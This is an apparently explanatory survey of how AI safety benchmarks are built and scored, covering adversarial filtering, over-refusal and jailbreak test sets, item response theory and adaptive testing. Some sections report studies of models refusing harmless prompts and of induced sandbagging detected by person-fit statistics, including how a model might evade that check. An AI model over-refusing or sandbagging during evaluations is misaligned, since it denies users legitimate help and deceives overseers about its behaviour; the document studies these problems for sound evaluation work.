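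Phang and colleagues still defend adversarial filtering as a workable way to make tests harder. They point out that rankings should become less stable as the easy items disappear, since models that are close to guessing will finish in a nearly random order. They also argue that contested items are worth keeping if the scoring changes. A tester could ask a model to predict how people's answers divide instead of marking it against the majority's answer. They advise testing a wide range of models and never judging a filtered test's difficulty by the filter model's own score.

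This defence is convincing when a developer wants to find failures and fix them, because it then matters little whether another model would have failed the same items. The defence is much weaker when the purpose is to compare the safety of two models, because the choice of filter can change which one appears safer.

Phang and colleagues found similar signs in tests that people had written against a model. In ANLI's second and third rounds, the filter model RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance, while most other models scored about at chance and only the largest did better. But they could examine only two such filter models, so this result is less certain than those for AFLite.

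### Whether the filter produced TruthfulQA's main finding

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. Larger models were generally less truthful. The smallest version of GPT-3 gave true answers to 37% of the questions and the largest to 20%. The best result for any model was 58%, from the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, compared with 94% for a person. If increasing a model's size made it less truthful, developers would be making the problem worse with each new generation.

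An obvious objection is that the largest GPT-3 was also the model used to filter the questions. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried each one several times on the largest GPT-3, and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without trying them on the model, which makes it possible to check the filter's effect. The first column of scores in this table is calculated from the published averages for all the questions and for the unfiltered ones. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means entirely true.

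| GPT-3 version, by number of parameters | 437 filtered questions | 380 unfiltered questions |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 175 billion (the filter model) | 0.14 | 0.28 |

The filter model scores half as high on the filtered questions as on the unfiltered ones. No other version's score drops by nearly as large a proportion. On the unfiltered questions, the largest version is slightly more truthful than the next largest but still less truthful than the two smallest. Filtering therefore exaggerated the trend but did not create all of it. GPT-Neo/J, a separate family of models that was not used in the filtering, shows the same pattern. On the unfiltered questions, its smallest version scored 0.38 and its largest 0.29.

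The 380 unfiltered questions are not a neutral sample, because Lin and colleagues wrote them after learning from the first batch which kinds of question GPT-3 got wrong. Two other checks support their preferred explanation, that larger models are better at imitating human writing, including its misconceptions. In the first, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into plain trivia while keeping the form of the sentence. Larger models did better on these controls, so odd phrasing did not cause their errors on the original questions. In the second, they reworded the original questions, which made little difference to the scores.

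The scoring rule also contributed to the trend. An answer such as "No comment" counts as truthful, and small models gave uninformative answers more often. The smallest GPT-3 gave informative answers 73% of the time and the largest 98%. The share of answers that were both true and informative was 14% for the smallest and 18% for the largest, so by that measure GPT-3 did not get worse with size.

Models released soon afterwards weakened the case that larger models generally do worse. Lin and colleagues list four that other groups tested, including OpenAI's InstructGPT, which learned from human preferences, and WebGPT, which could search the web. These models did better than the original GPT-3, and among the largest versions, scores began to rise with size again. Anthropic's model, one of the four, still showed the downward trend when its developers left out a training step meant to make its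 answers helpful, honest and harmless. The original finding therefore applied to models trained only to imitate text. WebGPT, the best of the later models, still scored well below humans.

TruthfulQA holds up fairly well here because it includes and reports an unfiltered set of questions. If it had included only the 437 filtered questions, readers could not have told how much of the trend came from using GPT-3 as the filter.

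### When several models do the filtering

A designer could use more than one filter model to avoid singling one out. In the example with models A and B, keeping every item that either of them fails gives 150 items. Each model fails 100 of these, so both score 33%. But a third model that is just as good will probably score higher than both, because the test leaves out the items that only it fails.

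OR-Bench, the over-refusal benchmark, shows how large such distortions can be. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, had a language model with few safety restrictions write harmful prompts and turn each one into five harmless prompts that sounded suspicious. Three other models then voted on whether each new prompt was really harmless. One that passed asks about legitimate ways to protect one's assets from being discovered. For a hard subset named Hard-1K, Cui and colleagues took the largest or newest models from several developers and kept about 1,000 prompts that at least three of them refused. These are the refusal rates for some of the models they tested:

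| Model | All 80,000 prompts | Hard-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.0% | 91.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.9% | 96.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 version | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 4.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.2% | 9.7% |

Since every prompt is supposed to be harmless, a lower refusal rate is better. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused almost four times as often as Claude 3 Opus on the full set, but much less often than Opus on Hard-1K. Somebody who saw only the Hard-1K results would conclude that Opus was by far the more over-cautious model, even though it refused only 9% of the full set.

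Claude 3 Opus was the largest Claude model of its generation, so it was presumably one of the filter models. Its refusals are certainly concentrated in the hard subset. It refused roughly 7,200 prompts in the full set, and about 13% of those are in Hard-1K. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the figure is about 2% of 27,800. (Cui and colleagues detected refusals by keywords on the full set and with GPT-4 on the hard one, but on two models they checked, the methods differed by less than 2.5 points.)

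Cui and colleagues acknowledge that selecting prompts by several models' refusals amplifies the results, and that the full set is a better guide to normal use. They also found that Hard-1K mostly preserved the order of models within a family, such as the three Claude 3 models. One exception was Meta's largest Llama 2 model, which refused slightly less often than the smaller Llama 2 models on the full set but more often on Hard-1K. Cui and colleagues suspect that the way they built the subset caused this.

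Mistaken labels may be a problem too. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote are harmful. At the top of that range, more than 1,400 of the 80,000 prompts would be mislabeled, which is more than Hard-1K contains. Models are much more likely to refuse a harmful prompt than a harmless one, so selecting prompts that models refuse will tend to keep these mistakes, and some of the refusals that count against a model on Hard-1K could be correct.

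Filtering can also favour the filter models if the designer keeps the items they handle well. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JMedEthicBench*, built a Japanese-language test of whether models refuse unethical medical requests. To be sure that the requests deserved refusal, they gave 3,350 candidates to five models from different developers and kept the 1,935 that at least two refused. This removed the requests that four or all five models were willing to answer, which may have been the most revealing ones. The remaining requests were developed into multi-turn conversations, and two language models graded the responses from 1 to 10 for safety.

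Liu and colleagues checked whether this gave an advantage to the five families of models that had done the filtering. They compared 15 models from those families with three general-purpose models from other developers:

| Family | Average safety score |
|---|---|
| Claude | 8.81 |
| GPT | 8.75 |
| Qwen | 6.27 |
| Gemini | 5.66 |
| DeepSeek | 5.62 |
| The three models from other developers | 6.17 |

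Two filter families scored much higher than the outsiders, and the other three scored about the same or lower. The models' average scores did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.30). Liu and colleagues conclude that Claude and GPT models are probably just safer.

They may be right, but the check is weak because it included only three outside models, so even a sizeable advantage could easily go undetected. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 0.03 to 2.11 points on the ten-point scale, which is compatible with almost no advantage or a very large one. Liu and colleagues also point out that Claude Sonnet 4, the only model that both filtered the requests and took the test, scored lower than Claude Opus 4.1. But Opus 4.1 is larger and newer and might have scored higher anyway. The researchers accept that they can't rule out a remaining effect and recommend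 that future designers validate the questions with people or fully independent models.

If the Claude models score well in this comparison between families, the cause could be that they are safe, that the filter suited them, or both. Adding more outside models would not separate the two causes. A better experiment would be to remove one family from the filter, select the items again, and check whether that family's scores change.

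### Selecting on some models and testing on others

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, ran that experiment. They started with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and used existing software to produce a large pool of prompts that rewrite those requests to get past safeguards. Four small open models served as the filters. Zhang and colleagues counted how many of the four each prompt defeated and kept the 500 prompts with the highest counts. They then measured how often the prompts worked on ten held-out models, which had played no part in the selection. They also tried other ways of choosing 500 prompts:

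| How the designers chose the prompts | Average failure rate of held-out models | Pairs of models with clearly different scores, out of 45 | Share of the 200 requests included |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the pool | 53.1% | 39 | 95% |
| Highest number of filter models defeated | 81.8% | 32 | 77.5% |
| Best prompts for each request in turn | 73.3% | 38 | 100% |

The failures of four small models thus predicted the failures of other models very well, including larger and newer ones. When Zhang and colleagues extended the test to 13 held-out models, ten of them failed more often than the filter models did on average, the opposite of what happened to model A. This is partly because one of the four filter models was unusually cautious, which lowered their average failure rate. It is also because a prompt ranked highly only if several filter models failed on it, so a weakness peculiar to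 one model was not enough.

But the harder test was worse at comparing models. Zhang and colleagues counted two models as clearly different if the 95% confidence intervals of their failure rates did not overlap. Random selection separated 39 of the 45 pairs, while selection for difficulty separated only 32. When nearly every model fails nearly every prompt, their failure rates are too close to distinguish. Taking the best prompts for each request in turn made the test somewhat less difficult, but it separated almost as many pairs as random selection. It also kept all 200 requests in the test, whereas selecting purely for difficulty left out more than a fifth of them.

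To look for bias, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark without the Llama models among the filters. A larger Llama model's failure rate fell from 93.8% to 93.6%. When they removed the Gemma model instead, a larger Gemma's rate fell from 90.2% to 88.6%. Removing Llama reversed the order of three pairs among the ten held-out models, and removing Gemma reversed two. Building a new benchmark from entirely different prompts reversed four, so the choice of filter family affected the ranking no more than the choice of prompts did.

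This is the best evidence that filtering by several models can be fair to related models, though it does not show that the method is fair to the filter models themselves. Zhang and colleagues write that every held-out model failed more than 60% of the prompts, but their bias check lists a Llama model with a failure rate of only 7.0%. Evidently, a few models can do well on prompts that most models fail.

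Holding out only one model from the filtering gives less information than holding out several. Baldini, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Keeping Up with the Language Models*, built a test of whether models read social stereotypes into sentences that do not support them. They kept items that at least one of three filter models got wrong, and left a fourth model, ALBERT, out of the filtering. The four models' average accuracy fell from about 95% on the original test to 57.5% on the new one. ALBERT's accuracy also fell steeply, to 68.9%, so the items were hard for more than just the filter models. ALBERT still scored highest of the four, and ELECTRA scored lowest, at 33.8%. ALBERT might be less biased than the others, or it might have benefited from being left out of the filtering. Holding out each of the four models in turn would have helped to separate these explanations.

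### What people and the original pool can add

Held-out models and extra filter models can't find a bad label. If a prompt labeled harmless is actually dangerous, all good models will refuse it, and their agreement will make it look like an excellent hard item. People have to check the labels, and they should do so after filtering, when the set is much smaller and mistakes make up a larger share of it.

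Checking the items by hand is often manageable. After filtering, Baldini and colleagues had 5,239 different machine-written sentences, which one team member read in about 16 hours. This reviewer rejected 1,463, or 28%. Most of the rejected sentences, such as one about white people's electricity use, made sense but did not express a stereotype, so a wrong answer about them would not have been evidence of bias. In a second round, two reviewers agreed on 93.7% of the items, and the team dropped the rest. Dropping them makes the remaining labels more trustworthy but also removes the borderline cases, where a model's behaviour may matter most.

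Filters can also remove both the easiest and the hardest prompts. The Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) runs candidate prompts for its benchmark SSPBench Safety on a panel of models and discards those that every model refuses or every model answers. It then estimates how much each remaining prompt would shift the ranking and prefers those that help distinguish the models. This should avoid the crowding that Zhang and colleagues saw when almost every model failed. But a regulator would want to know about the harmful prompts that every model answers, and leaving them out can make all the models look safer than they are, even if the scores correctly show which model is safer.

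Publishing results on the original pool avoids much of this problem. A random sample of 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench's full set would take no more effort to run than Hard-1K. For a model like Claude 3 Opus, which refuses 9% of the full set, the sample would estimate that rate to within about two percentage points. Cui and colleagues wrote the full set to provoke refusals, so even this rate would overstate how often the model refuses ordinary users. But it would not depend on which models were the largest or newest when they built the test.

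## Estimating difficulty from many models' answers

Adversarial filtering relies on the failures of a few chosen models, while item response theory (IRT) uses a table of results with a row for each AI model, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for a pass or a failure. A researcher uses the table to estimate a difficulty for every item and an ability for every model, both on the same scale. On a refusal benchmark, a pass is a safe response, so "ability" means a tendency to respond safely, and a difficult item is one that even fairly safe models often fail. IRT comes from educational testing, where thousands of people may take the same exam. Safety benchmarks test far fewer models, which causes many of the problems described below.

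### The two-parameter formula

Let $P$ be the chance that a model passes an item. The odds of passing are $P/(1-P)$, so a 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1. The logarithm of the odds is zero when the odds are even, positive when a pass is more likely and negative when a failure is. The most common version of IRT assumes that the log-odds rise in a straight line with the model's ability, $\theta$ (theta):

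$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a(\theta - b)$$

Here $b$ is the item's difficulty. When $\theta$ equals $b$, the right side is zero and the model has an even chance of passing. The item's discrimination, $a$, sets how quickly the odds improve as ability rises. Solving for $P$ gives

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}} = \sigma(a(\theta-b))$$

where $\sigma$ stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and gives the S-shaped curve that METR also uses.

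If every item has the same $a$, the formula is called the Rasch model. Two AI models that pass the same number of items on a Rasch test get the same ability, whichever items they passed. Once $a$ varies, the sharper items count for more. The ability estimate, as Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, show, is the value of $\theta$ at which

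$$\sum_j a_j x_j = \sum_j a_j P_j(\theta)$$

where $x_j$ is 1 if the model passed item $j$ and 0 if it failed. Take a test of two items, both with difficulty 0, whose discriminations are 0.5 and 2. A model that passes only the sharper item gets an ability of 0.86, and a model that passes only the other gets −0.86, although both scored 50%.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, ranked more than 3,000 models on five capability benchmarks. Between 23% and 31% of the models moved by more than ten places when ability replaced accuracy, though ten places is a small move in a field that size. *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations assume about capability, warns that readers can easily misinterpret such differences if nobody tells them that the definition of capability has changed. On a safety benchmark, the new definition weights each item by how well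 it separates the models in the table, regardless of how much harm a bad answer would do. A question about nerve agents that safe and unsafe models fail about equally often would hardly affect any model's estimated ability.

### How much one item reveals

Fisher information measures how precisely an item locates a model on the scale. It is the square of the curve's slope at the model's ability, divided by the variance of a single pass-or-fail result, which is $P(1-P)$. The slope of the logistic curve is $aP(1-P)$, so the information is

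$$I = \frac{[aP(1-P)]^2}{P(1-P)} = a^2P(1-P)$$

An item is most informative when the model has an even chance of passing it, and doubling the item's discrimination makes it four times as informative at that point. The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

Here is how this works for a model with an ability of 2 and items with a discrimination of 1.5:

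| Item difficulty | Chance of passing | Information per item | Standard error from 100 such items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

A tester would need about 550 easy items to measure this model as precisely as with 100 well-matched ones. Items that are much too hard are as inefficient as those that are much too easy, so a "hard" tier helps to compare models only if some of them can pass it.

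### Adaptive testing

An adaptive test applies this formula over and over, picking items to suit each model:

1. Start by assuming that the model has an average ability, usually 0.
2. Calculate the information of every unused item at the current ability estimate, and choose the item with the most.
3. Give the model that item and grade its response.
4. Update the ability estimate, which goes up after a pass and down after a failure.
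5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of items or when the standard error is small enough.

Li and colleagues stop the test when the standard error falls to a chosen level, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. They pick each item at random from the five most informative, so that the test does not rely too heavily on one type. Using 41 items from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, they estimated models' abilities close to those from all 5,600 items.

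The pass rate on an adaptive test means very little, because the test selects items that a model is about as likely to fail as to pass. A very safe model and a fairly unsafe one might both pass half of their items, so only their ability estimates are comparable.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried adaptive testing on six safety benchmarks. They split the models at random, estimated the item parameters from one group, and gave the adaptive test to ten held-out models. They then compared the ranking of those ten with their ranking by pass rate on the full benchmark, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The results are averages over 70 to 100 splits, and the table gives the number of items at which the adaptive test first reached 0.90:

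| Benchmark | Items in full | Models | Items used | Adaptive agreement | Agreement of random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 82 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 77 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 77 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 1,273 | 29 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 77 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 29 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

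On the first four benchmarks, adaptive testing cut the number of items by 80% to 99.9% and clearly beat a random selection of the same size, though the advantage on WMDP was small. On HarmBench, random items did as well as adaptively chosen ones. On SafetyBench, the adaptive test never reached 0.90, whereas about 556 random items did. One likely reason is that only 19 models were left to estimate two parameters for each of 11,435 items. Another is that the target was the ranking by plain pass rate. A large random sample is bound to approach that ranking, but a selection of items that separate models unusually well may not.

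An agreement of 0.90 also leaves room for errors in the ranking. If ten models are ranked and each of the five neighbouring pairs swaps places, the correlation between the two rankings is still 0.94. A short test of this quality can distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one, but it can't show which of two leading models is safer. Six items also can't replace AIR-Bench's coverage, because they could cover at most six of its 314 risk categories. A developer who wants to know whether a model will help with a particular kind of fraud still has to test it on that kind.

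WMDP is a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge related to bioweapons. Spagliardi and colleagues count a wrong answer as safe, so the test's "hardest" items are the questions that most models answer correctly.

Another large study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), also found that adaptive selection helped most with very short tests. About ten adaptive items estimated the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 25 items, the advantage shrank to between 4% and 21%. With 50, random items did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks in the study, so for many purposes a tester could pick 50 items at random instead of selecting them adaptively.

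Adaptive testing also often saves little money. Spagliardi and colleagues spent about $100 to run 29 models through all of SafetyBench and WMDP. Adaptive testing would save far more on tests that need human graders or long runs by AI agents, such as AISI's simulated network attacks. But such tests tend to have few items to choose from, and few models have taken them.

### Whether a spread at the top is a spread in risk

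Spagliardi and colleagues also argue that IRT can separate models whose pass rates are all near 100%. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models passed more than 95% of the items, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Two models with pass rates of 95.7% and 99.9% could differ by nearly five units in estimated ability, which sounds like a very large difference in safety.

On 1,000 items, those pass rates mean 43 failures and 1 failure. A simplified case shows how the logistic curve treats such numbers. Suppose that all 1,000 items have the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1, and that the estimate depends on nothing but the results. A model's ability, measured from the items' difficulty, is then the logarithm of its passes divided by its failures:

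| Failures in 1,000 items | Ability above item difficulty | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 3.1 | 0.16 |
| 11 | 4.5 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 1.00 |
| 0 | No finite value | |

Going from 2 failures to 1 raises a model's estimated ability by 0.69, about 28 times the 0.02 gained by going from 43 to 42, though both are an improvement of one response. A single response therefore changes the estimate most when there are few failures to base it on. A model with no failures has no finite ability estimate, because a higher value always fits its results better. This problem arose in AIMS's Rasch analysis of HarmBench, where one of 81 models had the same result on every item.

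Spagliardi's team keeps the estimates finite with a prior, a starting assumption about which abilities are likely. The prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and it pulls every estimate towards 0. Under that curve, only about 12% of models would have abilities above 1.19, but on Anthropic Red Team at least 87% do. The abilities are not distributed as the prior assumes, so "five units" does not mean five standard deviations of a normal population.

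Part of the spread reflects a real difference in behaviour, since chance could not plausibly explain 43 failures against 1. If users sent requests like those in the test, the worse of these two models would give a bad answer 43 times as often, which matters a good deal to a company with millions of users. This difference is hard to see in the percentages, but the failure counts show it without IRT.

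Differences among the very best models are much less reliable. In the simplified case, the gap between one failure and three is 1.1 units, based on only two responses. Those responses might not be harmful, because Spagliardi and colleagues count a response as safe only if the language model grading it gives the top rating. If the grader mistakenly marks down 1% of good responses, a model with one true failure will appear to have about 11, which lowers its estimate by 2.4 units.

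The items are also old. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team*, a data page on the benchmark, they come from transcripts of people attacking Anthropic's early models, and HELM Safety now reuses them as a fixed set. The attackers were responding to different models from the ones being tested. A model with an ability of 6 almost never falls for these particular attacks, but that is little evidence of how it would do against somebody adapting to its replies. To find out whether the spread in ability tracks risk, a researcher could run new attacks on the 67 models and check whether those with higher abilities resist them better.

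### Calibrating thousands of items on a few hundred models

Adaptive testing first requires calibration, which means estimating $a$ and $b$ for every item. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this on an unusually large scale for safety benchmarks. They collected one response from each of 192 chat models to each of 5,255 items, drawn from eight benchmarks that cover harmful requests, over-refusal and truthfulness. They dropped items on which every model had the same result, since these can't distinguish between models, and kept 5,067.

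For each benchmark, they looked for the item parameters that made the whole table of results most probable, averaging over each model's possible abilities. With so few models, this method can easily produce bad estimates. If the 30 least safe models all fail an item and all the others pass, a steeper curve always fits better, so the best estimate of $a$ is infinite. An item that only one model fails causes a similar problem for $b$, because the results barely limit how easy the item could be. The team therefore added priors that make extreme values less likely.

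To see how much this helped, they split the models into two halves at random and calibrated the items on each half separately. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, then looked up the same items' discrimination in the other. Averaged over ten splits, these are the shares that remained:

| Benchmark | Without priors | With priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
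| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

The highest discrimination estimates are partly due to chance. Adaptive testing makes the error worse because it favors items with these high estimates and squares the estimates when calculating information. If an item's true discrimination is 28% of the estimate, its peak information is only 8% of what the tester thinks it is. At 68%, it is still less than half. The full set of 192 models should give steadier estimates than either half of the set, but an adaptive test that stops at a chosen standard error will probably stop too early.

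Discrimination estimates generally seem less reliable than difficulty estimates. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared estimates for translated versions of two capability benchmarks, each taken by about 100 models. The difficulty estimates agreed better across languages than the discrimination estimates did.

The Rasch model would avoid this problem because it uses a single discrimination for the whole benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected it because the estimated discriminations within each benchmark varied roughly tenfold, and a standard significance test ruled out equal values on all eight benchmarks. But the Rasch model did better on seven of the eight by the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters heavily. The team attributes this to the size of the penalty. They are probably right that some items discriminate much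 more sharply than others, but about 170 models may not be enough to tell which. The Rasch model also predicted well where AIMS tried it. Given one pass and one failure held out from fitting, it gave the pass the higher probability 92% of the time on HarmBench.

### Detecting suspicious patterns of answers

Two models can pass the same number of items in very different ways. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones has an unlikely set of results, which in a human exam may suggest cheating or carelessness. Person-fit statistics measure how unlikely the set is. One of the most popular, written $l_z$, has this formula in Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*:

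$$l_z = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - P_i)\,\ln\frac{P_i}{1-P_i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i P_i(1-P_i)\left(\ln\frac{P_i}{1-P_i}\right)^2}}$$

The numerator compares each result with its predicted probability and gives the most weight to items that should have been near-certain passes or failures. The denominator is the amount of variation expected from chance. A strongly negative value means that the results don't fit the estimated ability.

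For example, take a model with an ability of 0, three easy items with a difficulty of −2 and three hard items with a difficulty of 2, all with a discrimination of 1.5. The model should pass each easy item 95% of the time and each hard one 5% of the time. Each of these patterns has the same score and gives the same ability:

| Easy items passed | Hard items passed | Score | $l_z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
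| 3 | 0 | 3 of 6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 of 6 | −3.3 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 of 6 | −11.0 |

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used $l_z$ to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately changes its behaviour during a test. The danger here is that a model acts more safely when it knows it is being evaluated. They produced this behaviour by adding an instruction that told the model it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every item in some runs, only to the category of harm where the model was weakest in others, and only when a trigger phrase appeared in others. The test used 196 items from HarmBench.

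They flagged a run if its $l_z$ was at or below −0.87, a threshold that 10% of 171 ordinary models also fell below. Setting the threshold from real models was sensible because the standard normal distribution, which many users of $l_z$ have assumed it follows, would put the 10% threshold at −1.28 and miss some suspicious runs. Sinharay explains that $l_z$ values are less spread out than that distribution when the tester has to estimate ability from the same results.

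| Where the model was more cautious | Runs flagged by $l_z$ |
|---|---|
| Its weakest category of harm | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Items with a trigger phrase | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Every item | 11 of 31 (35%) |

A model that is more cautious on every item mostly goes undetected because its results look like those of a safer model. To detect such models, the team gave models a 40-item test and compared the estimated ability with an earlier estimate for the same model. This flagged 84% of the runs in which the model was more cautious on every item, and the two checks together flagged 94% to 97% of all three types. But the comparison requires an earlier estimate from when the model was behaving normally, which wouldn't exist for a model that had been cautious in every test since its release.

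False alarms are also a problem. If 5 of 100 models sandbag selectively, the $l_z$ check would flag four or five of them, along with nine or ten honest models, so about two-thirds of the flagged models would be honest. A flag is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing by a model's developer, though it does justify a closer look at the model's responses. An honest model could have an odd pattern because its developer trained it hard on refusing cybercrime and neglected other topics.

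The sandbagging models were also an easy test because they followed a written instruction. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that models trained to vary their behaviour might be harder to catch. A model that could roughly predict which items are hard for other models could go on failing those and behave well on the rest, which would improve its score while its $l_z$ still looked normal.

### What the estimates take for granted

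All these calculations assume that a single scale describes the models' behaviour on a benchmark. This assumption is doubtful for safety as a whole, and Fonseca Rivera's team found that three scales fitted their eight benchmarks better than one.

They also assume that items are independent once ability is taken into account, so that knowing a model failed one item doesn't help predict whether it will fail another. Safety benchmarks often violate this assumption. The early MLCommons benchmark put the same sentence fragments into 32 templates, and a model that explains how to make a bomb under one wording may well do so under the next. Suppose that the 100 well-matched items in the earlier example were 20 requests, each worded in five nearly identical ways. If all five wordings always gave the same result, the test would provide only as much information as 20 items, and the standard error would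 be 0.30 instead of 0.13.

Evidence on how well IRT fits capability benchmarks is mixed. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and found that items remained related after accounting for underlying abilities, whichever structure of abilities they tried. Li and colleagues found that IRT fitted five capability benchmarks acceptably or well by conventional standards, but they had first removed items that barely separated the models, which probably improved the fit.

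Estimating difficulty this way treats the models as a sample of independent test-takers. In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu found that errors in the item parameters shrink with the square root of the number of models, so halving the errors takes four times as many models. Asking the same model again makes its results less noisy but does not add a test-taker. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation methods across 18,000 simulated combinations of conditions. Traditional methods could become impractical on large benchmarks, while faster ones could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve. Both conditions apply to much of the data that Spagliardi and colleagues used, although their good results on held-out models suggest that rankings can be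 reliable even when the estimates for individual items contain a lot of error.

Researchers can include more models by pooling results from several leaderboards, but the leaderboards may not be comparable. Takayama and Shimizu combined two that used the same general-knowledge questions. For the 22 models on both, ability estimates tended to be higher on one leaderboard than on the other, largely because one recorded only whether the answer was right and the other recorded the probability the model gave to the right answer.

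### Families of near-identical models

Many of the models in these tables are closely related, because developers release several sizes and versions of the same model, and other people retrain, merge or compress them. Near-copies add rows to the table without adding much evidence, a problem Hardy and colleagues call pseudo-replication. It makes the estimates look more precise than they are and biases them towards the largest family. If 192 models behaved like 60 independent ones, errors in the item parameters would be about 1.8 times as large as those calculated by treating all 192 as independent.

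In the table that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compiled, 36 of the 192 models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Suppose that all 36 fail an item because of a quirk in their shared training data, and every other model passes it. If Qwen models also tend to be less safe than average, the item will seem to separate safe models from unsafe ones sharply. An adaptive test would then favour the item for models from every developer, even though it only detects whether a model is from the Qwen family. Takayama and Shimizu saw a similar family pattern in general-knowledge questions on politics, where the relation between average score and estimated ability differed for a group made up mostly of models derived from Mistral's.

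The similarity between related models is hard to measure. Among the 8,911 possible pairs of 134 models with complete results, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found only 41 that a 40-item test could not distinguish on any of the eight benchmarks. In 24 of those pairs, both models came from the same company. The two models in each of the 41 pairs still got different results on a median of 1,052 items, which suggests that they are not copies of each other. But part of that disagreement is noise. When the team sent the same items to the same model again, the graded results changed on a median of 2.8% of items in one benchmark and 25% in TruthfulQA, where the grading method is sensitive to small changes in wording.

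A method also looks better in testing than it is when the held-out models are related to those used for calibration. Spagliardi's and Fonseca Rivera's teams both chose their held-out models at random, so a held-out Qwen model would usually have been tested after calibration on many other Qwen models. A fairer trial would leave out whole families, as Zhang and colleagues did when they removed the Llama models from their filters. Li and colleagues ran such a trial for capability benchmarks and report that the item parameters carried over reasonably well to the omitted families. The same trial on refusal benchmarks would show whether a new company with an unfamiliar model could trust a ten-item test's estimate of the model's ability.

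## Whether safety is one scale on which items can be ranked

Ranking items from easy to hard assumes that a model safe enough for a hard item is usually safe on the easier ones. Arithmetic works roughly this way, since people who can do long division can nearly always add. Safe behaviour may not. Suppose that one item disguises a request for a weapon as a chemistry exercise, while another asks openly and then pleads for thirty messages. Two models face each item many times and respond safely at these rates:

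| | Disguised request | Thirty messages of pleading |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 40% |
| Model B | 40% | 95% |

The pleading is harder for A and the disguise is harder for B, so no single ranking of the two items fits both models. Item response theory (IRT) cannot put them on a single scale by adjusting the items' difficulty and discrimination. In its standard formula, the chance of passing every item rises with ability, so the model with the higher ability should do better on both items, but neither model does.

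Real benchmarks are never this clean, and a few crossed results can be due to chance. Researchers therefore ask how much of the variation between models a single scale can explain.

### How many scales the benchmarks need

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues took the 134 models with complete results and estimated each one's ability separately on eight benchmarks. They then used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying scales, or factors, that could account for the correlations among the eight abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors as follows:

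| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both consist of harmful requests, correlate at 0.89, so they rank models in nearly the same order. OR-Bench-Hard, a set of supposedly harmless prompts that leading models had refused, correlates with them at between −0.77 and −0.67. A higher score is better on all three, so the models that are best at refusing harmful requests tend to be the worst at answering harmless ones. A model can therefore climb one hard tier by sliding down another. (Mislabelled prompts in OR-Bench-Hard may account for some of this.)

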